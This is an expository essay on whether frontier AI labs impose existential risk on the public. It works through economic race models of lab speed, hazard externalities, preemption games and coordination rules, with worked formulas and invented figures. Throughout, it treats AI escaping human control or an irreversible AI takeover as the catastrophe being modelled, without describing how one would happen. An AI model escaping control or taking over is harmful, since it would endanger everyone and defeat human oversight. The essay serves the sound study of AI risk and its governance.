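# Does Advancing Frontier AI Impose Existential Risk on Everyone Else?

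## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They train each new model with more computing power or better methods than the last, and they sell access to it. Some people in the field, including some who run these companies, believe that a capable enough system could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people, and that the worst outcomes include human extinction. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, quotes a statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

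One claim is that a lab that improves the best AI systems keeps most of the reward but increases an existential risk that falls on everyone, including competitors and the general public. A second claim is that a developer who follows with a weaker model adds much less risk, because a more dangerous model already exists. If both are right, restraint matters mostly at the leading lab, and a trailing lab has a fair excuse for carrying on. If the second claim is wrong, that excuse is weak. If some advances lower the risk, the complaint against the leader needs qualifying too.

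The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. This includes unreleased models, since a lab can advance the frontier without telling anyone. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer whose best model is weaker. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes how leading developers advance the frontier, typically by training at greater scale and with more efficient architectures and algorithms, and notes that new models often have abilities their developers did not foresee. It also predicted that extreme risks would be concentrated at the frontier in the near term. That is close to the claim itself, but it was a forecast rather than a measurement.

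An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential catastrophe is global and terminal. Bostrom would not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential catastrophe, because humanity as a whole could still recover.

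### Externalities, and why nobody can bargain this one away

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it, and that the actor neither pays for nor gets paid for. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, gives the example of a bakery whose machines keep the neighbours awake. A baker who pays for soundproofing has to charge more for bread. Shoppers may well prefer a quiet street, but buying one loaf makes no audible difference, so they buy the cheaper bread and the baker loses trade to noisier competitors.

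Economists have two standard remedies. The first is a tax equal to the harm, named after Arthur Pigou, whose 1920 work Tan cites for the general problem. The baker pays the tax for the noise and will install quieter machines whenever that costs less. To set the tax, the regulator has to know how large the harm is. The second remedy comes from Ronald Coase, who pointed out that the parties can sometimes do without the regulator. If the law settles whether the baker has a right to make noise or the neighbours have a right to silence, and if negotiating is easy, the side that cares more can pay the other to give way. The baker might give the neighbours free bread, or the neighbours might jointly pay for soundproofing.

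*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* then extends the bakery example to larger scales. If the smoke covers a whole city, the baker cannot negotiate with each household, but a city government can measure the air and set limits. If it covers the whole planet, no single government has jurisdiction. The example resembles AI risk if the harm also takes years to appear and people disagree about whether it is a harm at all.

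Coase's bargain breaks down for several reasons when eight billion people face one lab. Anyone who pays the lab to slow down also protects people who paid nothing, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. The next lab can then hold out for its own payment. Bostrom warned in 2002 that such strategic bargaining could make it infeasible to buy off every irresponsible party, even if everyone would gain from a deal. A reader's comment under the essay adds that the parties do not know which systems are dangerous, and that the deeper problem is property rights. A bargain needs a court to enforce it, and an AI takeover could destroy both the court and the government behind it.

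The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania, observes that future generations have the most to lose but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. The lecture concedes that this counts as an externality only for those who give moral weight to lives that might never begin. Pigou's charge works better than bargaining when many people are affected, because they do not have to negotiate together. But someone must still set the rate, enforce it across borders and collect the money in advance, because after an extinction no one would be left to pay or be paid.

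### The lab lives downwind

The danger from frontier AI differs from ordinary pollution mainly in that an AI lab cannot escape the harm it causes, whereas a factory owner can live upwind of the chimney. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stake of every lab. Each lab therefore has a selfish reason to take some care, but it ignores the part of the added danger that falls on others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Tan draws the same contrast with the textbook case. In a race between two players, each considers its own loss from ruin, which is half the loss to the pair.

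That half is a share only of the harm to Tan's two players, and Gan's model omits losses outside the labs. Half would be a substantial share if it covered all the harm, but including the public changes the proportions greatly, as a small example shows.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and a market value of $1 trillion, a catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, and each life is valued at $1 million. Economists derive such values from what people will pay to avoid small risks. A person who pays $1,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of death implicitly values their life at $1 million. The lab is considering an advance that would bring it $20 billion in profit and bring the world, including its customers, $1 trillion in benefits of all kinds, not counting changes in the risk of catastrophe.

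| Invented figures | The lab | The world |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake | 5,000 | 8 billion |
| Value of those lives | $5 billion | $8,000 trillion |
| Value of the company | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss from one added percentage point of risk | about $10 billion | about $80 trillion |
| Gain from the advance | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| Largest added risk that the gain would cover | about 2 percentage points | about 0.0125 percentage points |

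The lab counts about $1 of every $8,000 in expected losses. If the advance adds one percentage point of existential risk, the lab has a net expected gain of $10 billion, while the world has a net expected loss of about $79 trillion. Halving the value of a life or doubling the value of the company barely narrows the gap, and giving any weight to future generations widens it.

The percentage point is much less secure, because the example simply assumes it. On these figures, an advance that adds a thousandth of a point would still be a net benefit to the world, and one that lowers the risk would be better still. The example also assumes that the lab weighs only its own money and lives. A chief executive who cares about strangers or grandchildren will count more than what is in the left-hand column. One who is sure that a rival would take the same step next month will feel that even the $10 billion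 does not really depend on the lab's decision.

### Lost customers and added danger

When a lab releases a better model, its rivals lose business through no choice of their own, but the claim is about a different harm. The customers who switched have gained, and the revenue has moved from one company to another. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and do not normally treat it as a market failure. If the new model were perfectly safe, the rivals would still lose sales, and any harm that disappeared would be the added danger. Gan makes the same distinction between the contest for the commercial prize and the shared hazard.

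People at rival companies also bear the added danger, since they too would die in a catastrophe. Lost sales can also cause danger. If a rival responds to a better product by cutting its testing from three months to three weeks, the public faces a new risk that the leader helped create. The harm to count is the danger from the shortened tests, regardless of what happened to the rival's revenue.

### Hazard, total risk and marginal risk

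Hazard is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan illustrates it with a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year the hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

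There are two kinds of hazard, and speed affects them differently. State hazard builds up for as long as a condition lasts. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of asteroids. The longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely a collision becomes. Step hazard comes from moving to a new condition, and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. Gan assigns both kinds to AI, because a model in use adds danger every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds danger for each unit of capability gained.

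Whether slower development reduces risk depends on the mix of step hazard and state hazard. When step hazard dominates, the danger comes from the advance itself, and delay helps if the extra time goes to safety research. When state hazard dominates, slower development means more time at each dangerous level. Gan analyzes the extreme case of constant state hazard and no step hazard, and finds that slower development increases the risk. A follower takes no new step at the frontier, but it does put one more capable system into use, so it may still add to state hazard.

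Total risk is the overall probability of catastrophe. Marginal risk is the amount that one developer's action adds to it, given what the others do. If two labs are a month away from building the same dangerous system, total risk may be high even though either lab's withdrawal would change it very little. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies this reasoning to individual engineers, arguing that someone who expects AI to kill everyone can still justify working on it because quitting only matters to the extent that the replacement is worse at the job. The arithmetic is hard to fault for one engineer, but every engineer can reason the same way, so a whole industry can move toward an outcome that all its members want to avoid. A commenter on the essay objects that this excuse does not apply to a chief executive, who decides where the company's resources go.

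A fair comparison between leader and follower has to state both claims in terms of marginal risk. It would be unfair to count the whole danger of the leader's new system but only the difference that the follower makes, because the leader's rivals might have built a similar system a little later.

### How an advance could harm other people

Advancing the frontier could create risk most directly through the new system itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A more capable model is more likely to meet that standard. The claim about followers looks strongest here, since a weaker model of the same kind can usually do less. That weaker model adds less risk if the leader's model is already publicly available than if the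 leader has restricted access to it.

Methods also spread. Bostrom recalled how Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every mouse, and then quickly published the work. He argued that once many parties share a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard. AI labs can pass on a method by publishing it, by having it stolen, or just by showing that an approach works. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that frontier models may also enable the development of still more dangerous systems, a route to further spread that mousepox lacked. A follower can add greatly to the spread if it releases open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter.

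A developer can pressure its rivals to speed up even if no knowledge passes to them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists this pressure among the externalities of acceleration, because when one developer speeds up, its competitors must speed up too or lose their position. The paper also claims that accelerating is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, which is a much stronger claim and needs a model of the payoffs to support it. Followers can exert pressure too, since a lab with a rival close behind has more reason to hurry than one with a long lead.

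Faster AI development leaves less time for safety work. Testing, lawmaking, monitoring and research on how to control AI systems all take months or years, and some of this work goes no faster when a lab buys more chips. The Australian Treasury lecture models the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. An advance adds to dangerous capability at once, but whether it also adds to defensive capacity depends on what the lab does with the new system and whether defenders get to use it first.

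### Where the idea came from

In 2002, Bostrom proposed two ideas that the claim draws on, though he did not reach its conclusion. He called the reduction of existential risk a global public good, and he wanted some institution through which the world could share the cost. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain that a public good is one that nobody can exclude others from and that one person's use does not diminish. A stable climate is a standard example. Whoever provides such a good pays for it, but nearly all the benefit goes to others. Raising existential risk creates an externality by the same logic, since whoever raises it keeps the gain while others bear nearly all the harm.

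Bostrom also proposed differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He doubted that a ban on any commercially valuable technology could fully prevent its development. He thought it more realistic to influence the order in which technologies arrive, such as developing vaccines before engineered viruses, and defences against self-replicating machines before the machines themselves. He included superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) still argues that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for people now alive, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery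 for an otherwise fatal condition.

The term externality comes from economics. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* used it to explain why people who generally trust markets should distrust them on this subject. Blomquist and colleagues defined safe development as protection against the negative externalities of AI systems while preserving their benefits. They added that companies will spend too little on it because they pay for safety measures themselves but share the benefit with everyone. The Australian Treasury lecture calls extinction "the last externality" and proposes that economists examine how every frontier technology affects the hazard rate. Gan's hazard externality covers only the danger that a lab's speed adds for other labs, which makes it narrow enough to calculate.

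## How much of a shared hazard a racing lab counts

Gan imagines three equally capable labs and compares the speed each would choose for itself with the speed they would choose under a common rule that limits them all. The comparison covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. The number of labs and the main targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Using those inputs, Gan finds that a common rule would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent.

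### What a month of delay buys

A lab's main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Each lab in the model divides its compute among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Each lab chooses a share for capability research, which stays the same throughout, and customers get the rest. At full speed, capability research takes 50 percent, leaving 45 percent for customers.

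Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. Better models also speed up research, so by the end of the takeoff the same compute yields progress ten times as fast as at the start. As a result, a lab at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 3 more to finish. Gan places three quarters of the full-speed danger in those last 3 months.

Cutting research delays arrival by less than one might expect. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and a slower lab reaches each later level with more compute than it would otherwise have had. A lab that devotes a share x of its compute to research arrives after T months, where

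2<sup>T/12</sup> = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent moves arrival from 18 months to 22.1.

The danger at any moment is

λ = (h + k·f) · e<sup>−S</sup>.

Here λ is the hazard per month, h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and f is the pace of those gains. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both kinds of hazard, and knowledge gained early also reduces the hazard from every later model. In the baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. During a pause, step hazard stops, while state hazard continues but declines as S grows. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of λ over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39, half from state hazard and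 half from step hazard.

One more month of delay therefore has two opposite effects. Safety researchers learn more before each new level arrives, which reduces the hazard still to come, but the world spends longer with dangerous systems in use. Gan calls the net reduction in H the value of a month, V. When labs put half their compute into research, a month's extra knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so V is 0.083, allowing for rounding. If H starts at 1.39, that reduction lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

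V is large when labs go fast and shrinks as they slow down, because less hazard remains to remove. A lab keeps slowing until V has fallen to what the lab would lose from another month of delay, so the speed of the race depends on what a lab counts as a loss.

### Where each kind of lab stops

If a common rule delays all the labs by a month, no lab's chance of winning the market changes. The only cost is that their future earnings are worth slightly less because they come later. At a discount rate r of 3 percent a year, those earnings lose 0.25 percent of their value for each month of delay. The labs jointly accept a month of delay as long as it removes at least that much hazard, and they stop delaying where V = r.

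Suppose each lab decides alone, but a lottery awards the commercial prize, so speed gains a lab nothing. A lab that delays by a month still loses r, but it reduces only the hazard from its own research, which is 1/N of the total when there are N labs. Its chance of survival improves by V/N, so it stops delaying when V/N = r, or V = Nr. With three labs, the total hazard must fall by 0.75 percent before one lab accepts a month's delay. The other two labs share the protection without losing r.

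A prize for speed adds another cost. Every lab that survives keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π. The prize's share of everything at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB). A parameter κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against any given rival by e<sup>κ</sup>. For a lab level with its rivals, arriving a month late then costs κ(N−1)π/N of what it expects to earn. It stops where V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives

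V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

In the baseline, κ is 0.075 and the prize is 3B, which makes π one half. Each of three level labs has a one-in-three chance of the prize and expects to earn 2B in all. Arriving a month late lowers a lab's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected earnings by 0.05B, or 2.5 percent. Discounting adds 0.25 percent. The lab therefore wants 2.75 percent less risk to itself in return for the month. Because it counts only a third of the hazard it removes, the total hazard has to fall by three times as much, about 8.3 percent. Gan attributes 0.25 of this to discounting, 0.50 to the hazard externality and 7.5 to the contest. That total is 33 times the figure at which a common rule stops.

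| Who decides, and what they count | Hazard cut that justifies a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard from their own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Separate labs with no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
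| All labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule comes close to a halt in capability research. It would be hard to maintain for 69 months if a rival abroad ignored it, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Most of the benefit of coordination disappears when Gan allows at most 12 months of delay. The best common rule then puts 7.7 percent of compute into research and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

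### How much of the gap is the externality

The 0.50 percent is only part of the externality's effect, so it doesn't show that labs race almost entirely for the prize. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would remove, or about 91 percent. If each lab is instead first made to count the full hazard from its own research, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the 69 points. Gan reports an average share of 65 percent for the contest over the two orders.

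The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that bears a third of the hazard it creates treats every reason to hurry as three times as strong, and the prize is the largest of those reasons. The contest adds 7.5 percent to the hurdle with the externality but would add only 2.5 percent without it. Gan's breakdown assigns that whole difference to the contest, but one could just as well assign it to the externality, whose part of the hurdle would then be 5.5 percent. Neither force alone comes close to producing the baseline race. Labs would devote 0.33 percent of compute to research with only the externality and 3.1 percent with only the contest.

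A lower estimate of the danger shifts more of the explanation from the contest to the externality. Gan repeats the exercise for a full-speed chance of 25 percent, with labs still racing at 50 percent research. A common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 points. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. The average is 44 percent, so by this measure the externality explains more than half. At 25 percent, a racing lab requires a hazard cut of 1.7 percent to accept a month's delay, 6.9 times the figure under the common rule.

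If the full-speed chance is below about 11.8 percent, the contest isn't needed to explain the race. The value of a month at 50 percent research is then less than the 0.75 percent that a lab wants even when speed wins nothing. Three labs that merely discounted the future and ignored each other's losses would therefore race at least that fast. In this model, people who put the danger at a few percent cannot blame the prize for the whole race.

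### When one lab slows down alone

If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent while its rivals remain free to choose their own level, the rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three labs. Most of that fall comes from the restrained lab itself. If the other two had stayed at 50 percent, the chance would still have dropped to about 61 percent, because one of three equal sources of hazard would have been almost eliminated. With milder restraint, a lab acting alone achieves a slightly larger share of the joint reduction. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so, which is 30 percent of the joint reduction.

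When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. Gan shows that they slow down too if the ratio of Π to B is above N(N−2), and speed up if it is below. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline ratio, so a small cut in one lab's speed doesn't change the others' speed. If the prize were smaller, one lab's restraint could lead its rivals to speed up. A mutual promise to go slowly would not be enough, because each lab would gain by breaking it. At the common rule's speed, another month of delay brings a 0.25 percent reduction in hazard, while a racing lab would want a reduction of 8.3 percent to wait that long.

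Adding labs makes each one more impatient, because each bears a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, research runs at 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, while with four, research reaches its 95 percent maximum and the chance rises to 81 percent. Gan holds the industry's total hazard at a given common speed fixed in these comparisons, to separate the change in incentives from the physical danger of another lab. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, labs can end up slower as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

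Racing also offsets much of the benefit of extra safety work. If every lab has to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5, a month of delay is worth less, so the labs raise research to its new maximum of 75 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule, it would be 4.1 percent with the same safety share.

### Publishing everything

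Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the labs as much as a common rule, which is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. The labs would then all work from the same frontier. Extra research by one lab would bring the finish closer for everyone, so no lab could get ahead and there would be no race.

The hazard externality would disappear too. In a race with separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival and bears a third of the hazard. With one shared frontier, its research is a third of the common effort, so speeding up advances its own arrival by only a third as much as if all three labs had done the same, and raises the hazard by a third as much. Because the benefit and the hazard shrink by the same factor, the lab weighs them in the same proportion as the industry would and stops where V = r. This works even if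 the labs don't care about one another, because having the same stake and timetable gives them the same interests.

The AI Futures Project applies the same logic on a smaller scale. It would require labs to publish the work they do on a fixed share of compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of the research but have to share the results with its competitors. The group is more doubtful about having the United States alone publish all its AI research, and says this depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

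Gan likewise leaves out foreign readers, and lists two other ways real releases fall short. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start during the delay, and a lab that holds back part of its research has a private reason to speed up again. An open-weights release may fall short in both ways, since it can come months after training and need not explain how the developer built the model. The equations also count only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so they omit the danger that someone will use a published method to attack people. The result is a good reason not to assume that secrecy always slows a race, but it is little help in judging whether a particular release is safe.

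### Testing the result

The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It estimated that regulation could lower the chance of takeover from 75 to 40 percent under a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk. Gan instead assumes that the 40 percent applies to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing and compute growth stopped, and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. The 69 months and the 6 percent follow from that assumption, so they are weak evidence of how long a real common rule should last.

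Gan also assumes the racing speed, at which labs put half their compute into research, and then finds the value of κ that makes it worthwhile for them. Discounting and the externality justify stopping at 0.75 percent a month, so the contest has to account for everything above that. If labs hurry because their founders want to make history or their investors are impatient, the calculation would still count those motives as the pull of the prize. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) provides a rough check on the assumed share. It reports that at least 73 percent of compute spending in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts was for something other than serving paying customers. That is consistent with heavy research spending, though the accounts do not show how much of it went to capability.

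The results are sensitive to κ. At the baseline value, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Halving κ leads racing labs to put 8 percent of their compute into research, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, while doubling it leads them to put in the maximum of 95 percent, with an 81 percent chance. Gan's comparison is more robust than the speeds. When Gan varies the parameters one at a time, removing the contest as the first step closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. A takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed gives nearly the same result as one that lasts 18. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads racing labs to put 50 percent of their compute into research, and at the baseline κ they put in the maximum.

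Each lab has to keep the same research share from start to finish, which makes restraint seem to require more delay than necessary. Most of the danger comes in the last few months, but with a constant share, much of the extra time comes early, when models are weaker. The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed compute limits for the same reason and prefers slowing down late. Labs that could slow down late might get much of the safety with less delay.

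Whether a lab's speed endangers its rivals depends on safety research. If researchers learned nothing during the takeoff, slowing down would leave step hazard unchanged and add months of state hazard. V would then be negative at every speed in the baseline calibration, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. V is also negative in the extreme case of constant state hazard and no step hazard, even if researchers do learn. In both cases a lab that speeds up makes its rivals safer, so the externality it ignores is a benefit.

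Both results depend on the danger ending when the takeoff does, for instance because a very capable AI still under human control helps to align its successors. If dangerous systems remained dangerous afterwards, finishing early would avoid less exposure. The more important unknown is how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says that nobody has measured this in units of hazard. Someone who thinks extra time would be wasted can coherently reject the complaint against fast labs, and the calibration cannot refute that view because it is built on the assumption that the time would be useful.

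Gan omits the public's losses. Including them would not change how fast the labs race, because the labs would still ignore them, but it would make the race look worse, because each lab would then count far less than a third of the expected loss. The 6 percent that remains under the common rule is the risk that three companies would accept for their own earnings, and people with no shares in them might well want less. Gan also omits the benefit to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would favor accepting more risk. Finally, Gan treats the three labs as equals, each adding a third of the hazard, so the result cannot show whether a leader adds more than a follower.

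### Tan's preemption game

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a bleaker conclusion from a simpler game. Two players, modelled on the United States and China, can each deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system able to perform all human cognitive tasks. Let A be the value of a safe system, I the cost of building it, and q the probability that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. Whoever moves second gets a share s of the value, close to zero in a winner-takes-all race. If the system is unsafe, each player loses D. The payoffs are

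leader: (1 − s)qA − (1 − q)D − I

follower: sqA − (1 − q)D.

Both lines contain the expected loss from ruin, (1 − q)D, which cancels when a player compares them. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the choice, and moving first is better whenever (1 − 2s)qA is greater than I.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system costs $100 billion, has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and would cost each player $10 trillion if it were unsafe. The winner takes everything. Moving first beats moving second once a safe system is worth about $111 billion. But a player that counts its own expected loss of $1 trillion should deploy only if the system is worth at least $1.22 trillion. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region. If the system is worth $500 billion, the leader expects to lose $650 billion and the follower $1 trillion, so each would rather lead, though both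 would be better off if neither deployed. Someone who counted both players' losses would wait until the system was worth $2.33 trillion. A larger loss from an unsafe system widens the region, because it raises the value needed to justify deployment without changing the value at which moving first beats moving second.

The cancellation depends heavily on what happens if a player waits. Tan's comparison assumes that the rival then deploys at once, with the same chance of ruin. If waiting meant that neither side deployed this year, it would avoid the danger for a year, and D would count again. Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works this way, because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from ready, the leader could ignore the rival and go back to weighing risks and benefits. Tan models the moment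 of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research.

The size of the loss cancels out, but the chance of failure still matters, because a player who deploys an unsafe system fails to win the prize. The size of the loss can matter too if players think one system is safer than the other. If the players in the example each think their own system is 90 percent safe and the rival's only 85 percent, letting the rival go first adds $500 billion in expected losses. That is more than the system costs to build, so they would deploy it even if it had no commercial value. Tan calls this extra motive a saviour premium, and it is strongest in people who fear the catastrophe most. By the same algebra, a player who thinks the rival's system is safer has a reason to hold back.

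Tan and Gan agree that a contest for a large prize makes each player go faster than the players would choose together. Sharing the prize slows Tan's race, much as a smaller κ slows Gan's, and nobody in Tan's race gains by going first if the shares are equal. They disagree about whether one player's restraint reduces the danger. When one of Gan's three labs slows down, its share of the hazard goes away, so it has some selfish reason to be careful, and more reason if the technology is more dangerous. In Tan's game, the danger arrives at the same time whoever brings it, so a careful player only loses the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, side with Gan on this point. In their model of two firms that adjust their speed over time, low risk leads to perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, although restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities.

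Tan's result applies well to two rivals who could each deploy the same system tomorrow. It is much less convincing for a lab with a six-month lead. If that lab delays deployment by a month, its rivals cannot deploy an equivalent system in that time and create the same danger.

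## Models and simulated races: the number of labs, the lead and the follower

Gan's and Tan's models leave little room for a follower, unlike the older model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams race to build the first true AI, and each is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models start from it.

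### How a follower can raise the risk without building anything

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team. Choosing more safety therefore slows a team down, and only the winner's choice affects the chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams. When E is 0, a rival's success is as good for a team as its own, and when E is 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

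Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its expected payoff is then slightly less than s − Δ, compared with s(1 − E) if it accepts defeat. The follower therefore does better by overtaking only if Es is greater than Δ. The leader deters the follower by choosing s = Δ/E, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as E. With E at 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A gap of 0.9 would reduce it to 10 percent.

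The follower in this example never builds an AI, so its own system adds no danger. But without a follower, the leader could choose complete safety. A trailing lab's argument that it adds little risk because a better model already exists doesn't address this kind of harm, which comes from how close the lab is to the leader.

To compare races with different numbers of teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the range between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by being careless. The algebra is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth Es more than losing. The price is an extra ε chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one race in n. The two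 sides balance when

s = μ/(nE),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams make carelessness cheaper, because each team is less likely to be the one that builds the AI.

When μ is 2, the formulas for the three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, E = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
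| Five teams, E = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, E = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, E = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the risk usually rises with the number of teams, and it never falls when enmity or knowledge increases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers between teams and anything that builds trust. However, if each team knows only its own capability, E is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

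The harm from knowledge depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to a race between two states in which luck plays a part. A parameter called decisiveness (m) sets how much a lead in performance counts. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When capabilities become public, the two states may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge makes disaster more likely than private knowledge does only when decisiveness is high, and makes it less likely in other races.

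A state can also do harm by overestimating a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that fear of a German bomb pushed the Manhattan Project forward, and that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

### More labs sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the abstract safety level with a budget. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

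In the model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, even allowing for the chance of doom, as long as the number of firms is below a critical value. Above that value, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose five equal firms are racing. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom means a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner expects to gain 60 and lose 80, a net loss of 20. A losing firm expects to lose 80, since it faces the same doom without the prize. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose. With a one-in-five chance of winning, a firm expects to lose 68 by racing. Quitting would help it only if that lowered the chance of doom by more than 6 percentage points.

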